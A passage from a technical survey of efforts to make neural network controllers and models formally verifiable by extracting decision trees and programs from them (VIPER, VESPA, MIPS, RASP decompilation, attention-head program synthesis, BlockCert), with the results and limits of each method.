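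The network and its 31-node tree both played perfectly in tests, keeping the ball in play for the maximum of 250 steps, but Z3 found a fault in the tree. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The network does not fail from this start, so the extraction introduced the fault. Nobody knows whether the network fails from some other start.

Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree's original action was bad. The other was to make the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The first repair shows an advantage of running code, because someone could find the bad rule and override it without changing the rest of the policy. The second leaves the policy unchanged and makes the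 task easier, which is sometimes possible with real machinery too.

On cart-pole, a tree with a single question and two leaves earned the full score of 200. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the tree keeps the pole up, but the proof is very limited. It covers only the first ten steps and replaces the true physics with a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

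Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its target from any nearby state. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, since the reward only required the pole not to fall. The tree they proved stable was instead trained to imitate a classical control method that works from the equations of motion, so it was not extracted from a network.

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" had no equations for Atari Pong, so it could not prove anything about winning or losing. It instead measured the tree's robustness, meaning how far the inputs can shift before the tree's action changes. At five randomly chosen states the margin was between 0.5 and 2.8, and each calculation took under three seconds. For comparison, the paper trained a network on the same variables and ran Reluplex, a tool for verifying networks, on it. Reluplex took between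 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour, even though it worked to a much coarser precision. Kohler and colleagues object that such timings compare two very different pieces of software as well as two kinds of policy. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the proofs about the trees.

### Longer proofs

Ten steps turned out to be far too few. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) ran VIPER again on CartPole, a standard version of the balancing task in which the pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart must stay on its track. The cart in the 2018 proof also had to move right, so these are new trees for a slightly different task. The team extracted 21 trees and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For 20 of the trees, they found starting states that led to failure.

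Three of these trees had nearly perfect average scores and passed a ten-step check. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 games would have about a one in 8,000 chance of including such a start. Many users could accept a failure rate that low, but Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is about hostile AGIs that look for these starts.

The verifier in *VESPA* begins with a box containing every possible starting state and cuts it along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree outputs a single action within each piece. It then computes where the physics takes each piece, draws a new box around the result, and repeats this for the next step. The new box can be slightly too big, so the verifier may raise a false alarm, but if no box contains an unsafe state, the tree is safe.

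König and colleagues also trace each failure back ten steps and train the tree further from there. On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The trees had learned directly by reinforcement learning, with no network to imitate. When Bastani and colleagues tried an older method of this kind on CartPole in 2018, it reached only about half the full score after 200,000 practice runs. For tasks this small, the network may no longer be needed even to discover the policy.

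The trees with longer proofs had a lower average score, 423 out of 500 compared with 496 before, perhaps because the extra training stopped each game at step 200 while the score counts up to step 500. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, since 40 of the 48 runs ended when the verifier ran out of memory on a data-centre graphics processor. CartPole's standard step is 0.02 seconds, so the average proof covers a little under two seconds of balancing. The trees are at most seven questions deep and use four input variables.

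The results were much better on another standard task, which has only two variables. In this task, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. None of the 12 original trees always reached the top within 200 steps. After the extra training, König and colleagues had a proof for every possible start in 53 of 60 runs, and the average score rose.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids extraction by training a controller that is already a program. The controller learns by gradient descent, as a network does, but it is exactly equivalent to a circuit of small lookup tables, so the two cannot behave differently. When a safety check fails, the method searches for an earlier action that would have avoided the danger and changes the circuit only for the affected states. It repaired unsafe controllers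 for three simulated tasks, including adaptive cruise control. The check can also establish safety for unlimited time, rather than for a fixed number of steps, if the set of reachable states stops growing.

### Larger tasks

Researchers have extracted decision trees for harder tasks than those for which they have verified the trees. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *MoËT* (2019), which divides the work among several trees, as matching the network more closely and performing better than VIPER. A version of MoËT can still be checked with the solver Z3. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) extends VIPER's approach to teams of agents, such as the traffic lights at seven junctions in Ingolstadt. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) warns that a small tree imitating a complex policy can perform poorly because it uses its few splits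 badly.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared networks to extracted trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Some of their average scores follow, and higher is better in every row.

| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −102 | −101 |
| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
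| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

On the first four tasks, the tree does about as well as the network or better. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the LunarLander network had overfitted, in which case the simpler tree would have lost some of the overfitted behavior. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which are simulated running and walking robots with 17 input variables each, the trees lose roughly half the score. The limit on leaves probably causes this loss, but raising it would make the trees harder to verify.

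Bastani and colleagues had also extracted a tree for HalfCheetah, with about 4,900 leaves, that scored 4,014 compared with its network's 4,189. The 2026 tree scored a quarter higher than this earlier one, but it reached only 56% of its network's score, down from 96%. This is weak evidence against Tegmark's conjecture that the extractable fraction grows with a network's ability. The comparison is rough because the later tree was much smaller and the two teams used different training methods. The conjecture is also about networks that write out their own knowledge, whereas these trees only imitated their networks.

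Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 small policies by imitation, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. Some fairly simple ones solved Pong, which had 20 variables in their version, and HalfCheetah. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 variables, but only about 400 of the policies were for Atari games, so this doesn't rule out a small program that can play it. The threshold for solving a task is also modest. For HalfCheetah it is a score of 3,000, which Ringer and Tokic's tree easily passes with little more than half its network's score.

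None of these studies proves anything about a tree that controls a running robot. The largest extracted trees they checked over a whole task are Farooq and Iqbal's 1,800-question drone controllers. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and nearly four hours for seven. Proofs now cover more steps and larger trees than in 2018, but the tasks are still toy problems.

### What the tree doesn't see

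The Atari Pong tree was trained to imitate a network that played from raw screen images. The tree's inputs are the ball's position and velocity, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Other code has to extract these numbers from the image, and the robustness calculation starts from these numbers, not from the image. The tree therefore replaces only the part of the network that chooses what to do. A tree that took pixels as input would have to use tests like "is pixel 3,071 brighter than 0.5?", and a single pixel gives very little information about where the ball is.

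Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable for safety-critical systems, and point out that most proofs need a model of the physics in terms of such variables anyway. This answer works well when sensors supply the variables directly, as in the pump example, or when the code in front of the tree is simple enough to include in the proof. Given only the drones' raw observations, Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched the networks just 78.2% of the time. To match them closely, the trees also needed quantities such as the distance to the nearest target. The model checker could compute these quantities, so the check covered them along with the tree.

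Verifying the tree gives much weaker assurance for a car with a camera than for Pong. A few lines of code can find the ball in Pong because it always looks the same, but the best known way to find pedestrians in a street scene is another neural network. If a verified tree brakes whenever a pedestrian is within 20 metres, but the perception network classifies a child as a shadow, the car will keep driving even though the tree's proof is correct. Engineers can't prove that the perception network detects every pedestrian, because that would require a formal specification of which images contain a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write one.

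Robustness margins help a little, since they measure how large an error in the variables the tree can tolerate. But the margins in Atari Pong were small enough for ordinary errors to matter. If the code calculates jerk from four successive positions, p₁ to p₄, as p₄ − 3p₃ + 3p₂ − p₁, an error of 1 in a single position can shift the result by 3. That is more than the largest margin Bastani and colleagues found, although the tree might still choose the right action.

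To use such margins, engineers also need a limit on the perception stage's error. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites work on conformal bounds, statistical limits estimated from sample data. Such a bound holds with a stated probability for scenes like those in the sample, so a proof that relies on it no longer guarantees its result for every input the car might meet.

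## Recurrent networks turned into Python by MIPS

A few months after Tegmark and Omohundro set out their plan, Tegmark's group at MIT built MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Opening the AI black box*. Unlike VIPER, MIPS looks inside the network it copies. It trains a small network on a task, then automatically identifies the algorithm the network has learned and writes it as Python. On a benchmark of 62 simple tasks, MIPS produced a correct program for 32.

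### From hidden states to formulas

MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a short list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. If x is the current item and y the output, each step computes

new state = f(old state, x)

y = g(new state)

where f and g are themselves small networks.

A finite state machine does the same job with a finite list of states. It has a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input, and an output for each state. For example, a machine that reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s needs only two states. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to extract such a machine from a recurrent network. We start from the hidden state before any input, feed in each possible symbol, and make each hidden state we reach a state of the machine. We then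 repeat this from each new state, treating identical hidden states as one.

There are two difficulties with doing this in practice. Hidden states that mean the same thing are rarely exactly equal, and the table can be enormous. Adding up the last five numbers, if each can be anything from 0 to 99, takes 100⁵ or ten billion states. MIPS therefore looks for a few whole-number variables inside the hidden state, and for formulas that update them. It works as follows:

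1. Train recurrent networks of various sizes on examples of the task, and keep the smallest that gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its outputs.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and translate each cluster into bits or integers.
4. Tabulate how these bits or integers change with each input, which gives a finite state machine.
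5. Find the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.
6. Insert the formulas into a Python template that loops over the input.

The simplification matters because even tiny networks have weights that look random. If we rotate or stretch the hidden state and adjust the weights to compensate, the outputs stay the same, so training produces one of many equivalent versions by chance. MIPS applies a series of transformations to find a tidier version, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For the sum of the last five numbers, the program is correct with or without simplification, but the unsimplified one is hard to read because it updates five variables using constants like 190, 480 and 483. After simplification, the five variables hold the last five numbers, and the output is their total.

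Michaud and colleagues call the translation into integers an integer autoencoder. Suppose a hidden state with one number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and the network is in effect storing 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the hidden state has several numbers, the points form a slanted grid, and MIPS uses a version of the same calculation to find the grid's directions and spacing. If the number of clusters is a power of two, the clusters may stand for bits instead, so MIPS tries every way of labelling them with bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

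Finding the formulas is called symbolic regression. For bits, MIPS can always list the combinations that should give 1, and it looks for a shorter formula when only the number of 1s matters. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If this fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols.

### Binary addition worked through

The network for binary addition reads two binary numbers one column at a time, starting with the rightmost. Its hidden state has two numbers, and f has four ReLU units. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states from this network, the points fell into four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram.

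There are four clusters because adding the two bits in a column to the carry from the previous column gives a total of 0, 1, 2 or 3. This total determines both the digit to write down and the next carry.

| Carry plus the two bits | Digit to write (a) | Next carry (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS starts without these labels. It has four anonymous clusters and four possible pairs of input bits, which make a table of 16 rows. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to label the clusters with two bits each. One that yields very short formulas uses the digit a and the carry b. With c and d as the bits in the current column, the update is

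next_a = b ^ c ^ d

next_b = b + c + d > 1

The symbol ^ means "exclusive or", so next_a is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The Python program repeats these two lines for ten columns and returns the digits. To add 3 and 1, it reads the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The first column totals 2, so it writes 0 and carries 1. With the carry, the second column also totals 2, so it again writes 0 and carries 1. The third column contains only the carry, so it writes 1. The digits are 0, 0, 1 from the units upwards, which is 4. This algorithm is called a ripple-carry adder.

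Other programs contain odd code left over from their networks. The program for bitwise AND should output 1 when both current bits are 1, which takes a single operation in Python. MIPS instead produced a program with two variables, one of which has a six-part formula that refers to the previous step. Checking all the combinations shows that the previous step never affects the output, so the program is correct but longer than necessary.

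The Python program for AND outputs exactly 0 or 1, so it is more exact than the network it was extracted from. That network has no ReLU units, and a linear function can't compute AND exactly. The network's reported error is what we would expect if every output were off by a quarter, in which case rounding would still give the right answer.

### Results on the 62 tasks

Michaud and colleagues compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 Turbo was given example inputs and outputs and had three attempts to write a program. Only programs that were 100% accurate counted as solutions.

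| Kind of task | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of all or the last few numbers | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Repeating the current or an earlier item | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Bitwise logic | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Parity (is a count of bits odd?) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Motion under a force | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Addition in base 2 to 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total modulo 3 to 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum, maximum, most frequent number | 5 | 0 | 3 |
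| Binary division by 3, 5 or 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 62 | 32 | 30 |

MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, including binary addition, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not. The comparison was uneven because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly, while GPT-4 Turbo had only a few examples to work from. They wanted to know whether MIPS could solve anything that a language model couldn't, and in January 2024 it could. The scores are now of historical interest only, since GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old.

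Extraction worked best on small, linear networks. For 23 of the tasks, the smallest successful network was entirely linear, with no ReLU units. MIPS solved 21 of these, but only 11 of the 39 tasks whose networks had ReLU units. When a linear network receives whole numbers, its hidden states automatically form a regular grid, so the integers are easy to find. MIPS produced no correct program from a network with more than seven numbers in its hidden state. The largest hidden state in the benchmark had 81, for a task that converts a row of grey pixels to black and white.

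### Where the failures happened

Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways MIPS failed, both in the step from hidden states to integers. In one, the hidden states almost form a finite state machine, but noise or ReLU units distort the grid. This happened when the task was to subtract the previous number's absolute value from the current one's. The resulting table had a few wrong integers. People could see the right formula from the table, but MIPS couldn't find it because it needs a formula to fit every entry.

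In the other, the network stores continuous quantities instead of whole numbers, so there are no clusters to find. This happens in the networks that output the most frequent number so far. Recovering their algorithms would require a method that allows non-integer variables.

Some of the other failures probably come from the limits of MIPS's searches. MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits but not for the last four. Three bits of memory make 8 clusters, which can be labelled in 40,320 ways, while four bits make 16 clusters, which can be labelled in about 21 trillion ways. Trying them all at a million labellings per second would take eight months.

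The running maximum looks like another case. Its network is one of the smallest in the benchmark, with one hidden number and two ReLU units, and it made no errors in the reported test. But MIPS's list of operations doesn't include a maximum. The usual way to build one from absolute values, (a + x + |a − x|) / 2, takes ten symbols when the limit is six, and it uses division, which isn't on the list either. Adding a maximum operation might be enough to solve this task. In base 3, the formula for the next digit is (b + c + d) % 3, where % gives the remainder after division. This is also over the limit, at seven symbols.

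A failure by MIPS doesn't always mean that the network was hard to understand. Michaud and colleagues say that many of the failures were narrow.

### One hand-made proof

Michaud and colleagues formally verified only one of the 32 programs, the binary adder, and tested the other 31 on examples. They translated the adder's Python code by hand into Dafny, a language in which the programmer writes a specification alongside the code and a theorem prover checks that the code meets it. They also had to write the intermediate assertions that the prover needed to verify the loop.

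The specification requires the output for any two lists of ten bits to equal the sum of the numbers they represent. The proof therefore applies only to numbers of exactly ten bits, although Michaud and colleagues describe the result as covering "any" binary numbers. There are about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so a computer could have proved the same thing in seconds by trying them all.

"Sum" also has a special meaning here, because ten-bit addition drops the last carry. The verified program therefore adds 1,023 and 1 and gets 0. This is standard in computer hardware and meets the specification, but it would be the wrong answer for somebody who wanted a calculator. The residual gap also includes the translation, since the proof covers the Dafny version and only the translator's care ensures that it matches the Python.

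A proof for numbers of any length isn't much harder. Checking the eight combinations of b, c and d shows that

next_a + 2 × next_b = b + c + d

In words, each column's digit and carry together are worth exactly what went into the column. Suppose that after i columns, the digits written so far plus the carry, which is worth 2ⁱ, equal the sum of the parts of the two numbers read so far. The equation shows that this remains true after one more column. It is true at the start, when everything is zero, so it is true for any number of columns. (The printed program always stops after ten, so that line would have to change.)

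Most of the other programs have similarly simple specifications. For the running total, the specification is "the i-th output equals the sum of the first i inputs". MIPS's program for this task is strange to read, but it is easy to prove correct because the number it stores always equals 884 minus the sum so far, and it subtracts that number from 884 at the end.

Even for tasks this small, a specification can have a gap. One task is to output 1 if the last two numbers are equal, but the first number has no predecessor. MIPS's program outputs 1 if the first number is 0, presumably because the training data treated the missing number as 0. A specification would need to define the correct output for this case.

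Michaud and colleagues wanted to automate the verification, and much of the manual work was writing Dafny's intermediate assertions. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write these assertions for more than 750 programs. The best success rate among models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3 was 68%.

### Later work

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) went well beyond the MIPS adder. They trained small recurrent models to control a pointer on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step, the model reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves the pointer. In one version, the model's weights are tables of probabilities of moving between states. Keeping only the most probable option in each case turns the model into an ordinary finite state machine.

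They give eight proofs that machines extracted from their models follow the target algorithms exactly. The proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication for inputs of any length. MIPS, by contrast, had failed at addition in every base above 2. They also extracted a universal machine, which can run any program written on its grid, from a model with 4,335 weights trained on 75 recordings of five programs.

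In tests, trained models that had seen additions of at most three digits were still right at 5,000 digits, the longest tested. But Papazov and colleagues could prove the models correct only with extra assumptions, which they supported by experiment. As with the pump and the drones, it was easier to prove something about the extracted program than about the network.

The improvement depended on much more informative training data. MIPS's networks were trained only on inputs and correct outputs. The 2026 models were trained on traces of a hand-written program carrying out the schoolbook method, which recorded every symbol the program read and wrote and every move it made, but not its internal state. Papazov and colleagues have a good theoretical reason for using traces, since Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone. But somebody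 had already written the algorithm, so learning it is not the kind of discovery that Tegmark and Omohundro want networks for.

MIPS has also become a baseline for extracting code from transformers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer designed for extraction. It reports results similar to those of MIPS on the discrete tasks the two share, and also handles tasks with continuous intermediate values.

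### What MIPS adds to the 2023 argument

MIPS automated Tegmark and Omohundro's second route, from weights to program, for 32 tasks, and at this scale the extracted programs lost no accuracy on the tests. The knowledge in the programs must have come from the networks, because MIPS had no textbooks or code to copy from, only a short list of arithmetic and logical operations. The network had therefore learned the ripple-carry adder that MIPS printed.

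However, MIPS trains a new network and makes it as small as possible, rather than extracting a program from a network that somebody already uses. A company with a large, useful network would first have to find a tiny one that does the same job, and nobody knows how to do that for translation or driving. People also chose all 62 tasks, mostly with known algorithms in mind. The benchmark doesn't show MIPS discovering entirely new algorithms, though Michaud and colleagues say it has the potential to. The tasks therefore can't test the capability objection, which concerns skills that people don't know how to program.

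The results support only the claim that extraction can be automatic when the hidden state amounts to a few bits or integers and short formulas describe how they change. A proof is then often easy, because each formula has only a few cases or is simple algebra.

*Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), the journal version of Michaud and colleagues' paper, presents MIPS as a proof of concept and "a small but nontrivial step". According to the paper, people widely regard formal verification as unattainable for powerful AI because networks are messy and because turning what they have learned into verifiable code seems too hard and labour-intensive. MIPS addresses the labour, but only for small networks. For larger ones, the paper calls for more reliable detection of integers, support for decimals and richer data structures, methods that work on transformers, and automated proofs.

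Even in the small networks, Michaud and colleagues found that a network storing several integers usually gives each its own direction in the hidden state, but the directions are slanted and shifted. They think this is because messy arrangements far outnumber neat ones and the network can decode them just as easily. MIPS can straighten out a slanted grid if the hidden state has at least as many numbers as there are integers to store. Zhang and colleagues point out that standard transformers often store features in overlapping directions, a phenomenon called superposition, which makes it hard to recover separate variables to build formulas from.

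## Programs in place of parts of a transformer

MIPS extracted programs from recurrent networks whose hidden states held at most seven numbers. Language models are transformers, which are far larger and work differently. In 2026, researchers rewrote some small transformers completely as programs. In language models, they have replaced only parts of the network with programs and kept running the rest.

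### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer updates these lists in two stages. First, attention heads copy information from one token to another. Then a small ordinary network, called a feed-forward layer, processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for each possible next token.

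A head first calculates how much each token should draw on each of the others. It computes a "query" and a "key" for every token, collects them in tables Q and K, and combines them into an attention matrix:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. QKᵀ compares every query with every key, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the row for "it" has 0.8 under "vase" and 0.2 under "shelf". The head then adds a mixture of 80% information from "vase" and 20% from "shelf" to the list for "it". Other, learned weights determine what information the head copies.

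### Small transformers rewritten completely

RASP, introduced in 2021, is a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) convert trained transformers into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. Each model has up to four layers, with up to four heads per layer, and learned a single task, such as sorting a list.

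The first step is to rewrite the whole transformer as a program with the same outputs. The program starts with two variables, one for which token is at each position and one for the position itself. Each further variable records what arrives by one route through the attention heads and feed-forward layers. This keeps most variables readable. For example, one might hold the share of each letter in the string so far, whereas a transformer's activation vectors mix many such quantities together.

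Transformers repeatedly rescale each token's numbers according to how spread out they are. The translation is exact as long as a fixed rescaling would work equally well. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that further training can adapt language models to a fixed rescaling with little loss.

The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows from two at the start to 11 after one layer and 1,406 after four, and the heads compare these variables in pairs. The program for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines.

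Huang and colleagues then prune the program by causal intervention, which means changing something inside the model and observing the effect on its output. If they can replace a connection with zero or a constant without changing the output, the program works without it. Because testing millions of connections one at a time would take too long, they attach an adjustable gate to each connection, or at first to each group of connections, and train the gates so that as many as possible close without changing the model's predictions much. Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables of weights with named operations from a library.

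The 16-million-line program shrank to three lines, which calculate how often each character occurs and output the most common one. MIPS had failed on a similar task because its network stored continuous quantities, but D-RASP variables can hold fractions.

Another extracted program copies a string in which no letter occurs twice. It labels each position with the letter before it. After writing a letter, it finds the position labeled with that letter and writes the letter there. To copy R K T, it writes R, finds the position labeled R, which holds K, and writes K. Researchers already knew this mechanism from language models, where they call it an induction head. In the sorting program, some tables matched nothing in the library, so people had to work out their meaning from the numbers.

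### The models that would not convert

Extraction succeeded mostly when a model had learned a rule that works for strings of any length. Huang and colleagues trained models on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 51 to 150. For eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, they obtained models that still worked on the longer strings and could extract programs from them. On the other three, the models failed on the longer strings and extraction failed too.

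They also trained models to recognise 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule, such as "every bracket is closed". Fourteen of the models worked on longer strings. Extraction succeeded for only nine of those 14, and for none of the three that did not work on longer strings.

Huang and colleagues think the models that failed on longer strings had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb, for which no short program exists. When they required a program to match the model only on short strings, they could convert some of these models but not others. A transformer can therefore do well on inputs like its training data even when this method can't find a short program in it.

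An extraction counts as successful if the program makes the same prediction as the model at every relevant position on at least 90% of sampled strings. This threshold is far too loose to certify the model, but that would not matter to someone who instead ran a program proved correct for the task.

### Proving things about transformer programs

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, developed the first automatic way to prove such things for C-RASP, a dialect of RASP that counts symbols and compares the counts. The following C-RASP program, written here in words, recognises balanced brackets:

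- opens = the number of [ so far
- closes = the number of ] so far
- violation = opens is less than closes
- balanced = there has been no violation so far, and opens equals closes

For the string [ ] ] [ both counts end at 2. But the first three symbols contain two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so the program correctly rejects the string.

Jiang and colleagues translate a C-RASP program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software in which every variable is an endless stream of values. A count becomes "the previous count, plus 1 if the symbol matches". Kind2, a model checker for Lustre, then tries to prove that a statement holds at every step for any input. To show that program A accepts only strings that program B accepts, they run both on the same stream and use Kind2 to prove that whenever A accepts the string read so far, B does too. If this holds in both directions,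 the programs are equivalent on strings of every length. If either direction fails, Kind2 gives a string that one program accepts and the other rejects.

In one experiment, the search started from a program that served as the specification and looked for a smaller equivalent one. It made random changes to a candidate program and, when a candidate failed on a string, added that string to the examples for the next round. With a five-minute limit, it succeeded for 15 of 18 formal languages, and the proofs took 10 to 91 seconds per language. In a harder experiment, the search had only labelled examples and a partial specification, and it succeeded for 11 of the 18.

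Verification caught errors that tests would easily miss. The program for balanced brackets that Jiang and colleagues learned from examples alone was right on 99.5% of new strings. With Kind2's counterexamples, the search found a program that is right on all of them. No tool can verify every C-RASP program, though, because even whether a program ever accepts a string is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it for every program.

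The programs in these proofs did not come from neural networks. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, which among other restrictions does not use positions, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP. So a program extracted from a transformer could in principle go into a verifier like this one if it fits the restrictions. The program for copying a string does not fit them, because it uses positions.

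Each of these tasks also had an exact definition of the right answer. Jiang and colleagues could write their specifications as programs because the languages had mathematical definitions, but no such definition exists for a good reply to a question in English.

### Python programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced individual attention matrices in language models with programs. They worked with BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a Llama model with three billion parameters. BERT and GPT-2 have 144 attention heads each, and the other two have about 700 each.

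They ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and recorded the attention matrices. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, a summary of the strongest links between tokens and asked for a Python function that would reproduce the matrix from the text alone. They then showed Claude where its function did best and worst, let it revise the function once, and kept the better version. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head, for about $150 in total.

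An earlier project page by the same researchers, *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, shows how simple such programs can be. One makes almost every token attend only to the next token. Another spreads a token's attention over the words grammatically linked to it.

Hayes and colleagues measure agreement by comparing the two matrices cell by cell. They add up the smaller weight from each cell and divide by the sum of the larger weights. If the head gives "vase" 0.8 and "shelf" 0.2 while the program gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the agreement is

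(0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67

Each row adds up to 1, so a score of 0.67 means that the program puts a fifth of the attention on the wrong tokens.

With the best program for each head, average agreement was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for the larger Llama model. BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, was much harder to match. An appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, and the paper does not explain the difference.

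The best program for a head was almost never the one written for it. In TinyLlama, a program written for another head fitted better in 99.9% of cases, and using it raised average agreement from 28% to 67%. So Claude often failed to describe the head it was given, but the full set of programs included a few general patterns that fit many heads. One very common pattern puts most of the attention on the first token of the text.

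### What replacing a quarter of the heads did

Hayes and colleagues then inserted the programs' matrices into the running models, starting with the heads the programs matched best. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts about as well as someone guessing among ten equally likely tokens. When they replaced 25% of the heads, the lowest average rise in perplexity they report is 16%, equivalent to a rise from 10 to 11.6.

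Perplexity is an average per token, so a 16% rise compounds over a passage. Over 100 tokens, it makes the correct text 1.16¹⁰⁰, or nearly three million, times less probable under the model. The passages were also the kind of simple story from which the programs had been derived.

Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads made no significant difference to scores on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set had 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of up to about 3.5 percentage points, and a small loss on any one set could go unnoticed.

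More importantly, deleting the same heads often did no harm either. GPT-2 did about equally well on the questions whether heads were replaced with programs or deleted, until roughly half of them had been replaced or deleted. For TinyLlama, the same was true up to about a third. On perplexity, programs did better than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and the larger Llama model, but in TinyLlama only beyond about a quarter of the heads.

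Hayes and colleagues suggest that the best-matched heads contribute almost nothing to the output, but they conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads. This conclusion seems too strong for heads where deletion works as well as replacement with a program. The heads replaced later are better evidence, because replacing them with programs clearly worked better than deleting them.

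Using a bad program can also be much worse than using none. When Hayes and colleagues used programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical pattern for a head that attends to the first token, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

Most of the model stays neural in all these tests, because a program supplies only the attention matrix. The network still determines what information each head copies and runs all the feed-forward layers and the remaining heads. About 14 million of GPT-2's roughly 124 million weights produce its attention matrices, so replacing a quarter of the matrices makes only about 3% of the weights unnecessary. The programs can also call spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard English parser is a small neural network.

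A proof about one of these programs would be of little use now. We could prove that a function always puts most of the attention on the first token, but we would learn almost nothing from that about what the model will write.

### What BlockCert's certificates bound

To turn facts about parts into a guarantee for a whole model, we need to know how an error in one part affects the rest. BlockCert, the system that Andric used to rewrite TinyLlama's blocks, addresses this problem. (A block is one layer of the transformer, with its attention heads and its feed-forward layer.)

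Each certificate bounds a block's error only on the prompts that Andric tested. It also records the share of tokens for which the error stayed below a small tolerance and contains digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can confirm the figures by rerunning the comparison.

Andric also proved a theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that combines the errors of the blocks. Suppose that the replacement for block i is never wrong by more than εᵢ, and that block j can enlarge a difference in its input by a factor of at most Lⱼ. Then the whole model is never wrong by more than the sum of

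εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j)

over all the blocks. For example, take three blocks that each have an error of 0.01 and can each enlarge a difference tenfold. The bound is 0.01 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 + 0.01 = 1.11, and the first block accounts for 90% of it.

The theorem requires an error bound for every possible input, but Andric supplies only measured errors. His limits on L are also far too high for a useful guarantee. Even if every block had the lowest limit, about 160,000, the first block's error alone would add a number with more than 100 digits to the bound.

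Real errors grow much more slowly. In another experiment, Andric reduced the output of the feed-forward layer in block 15 to a third. This changed the block's output by about 4.3 and the model's final list of numbers by up to 42. The change grew tenfold over the six remaining blocks, or about 1.5-fold per block.

The change also led TinyLlama to refuse three of 12 harmful requests, up from none, while it still answered the harmless ones. That is an improvement, but an inaccurate replacement for a block could presumably also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. The test was small and detected refusals by looking for stock phrases.

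### The capability objection

These results support the objection that no manageable program can do what a language model does.

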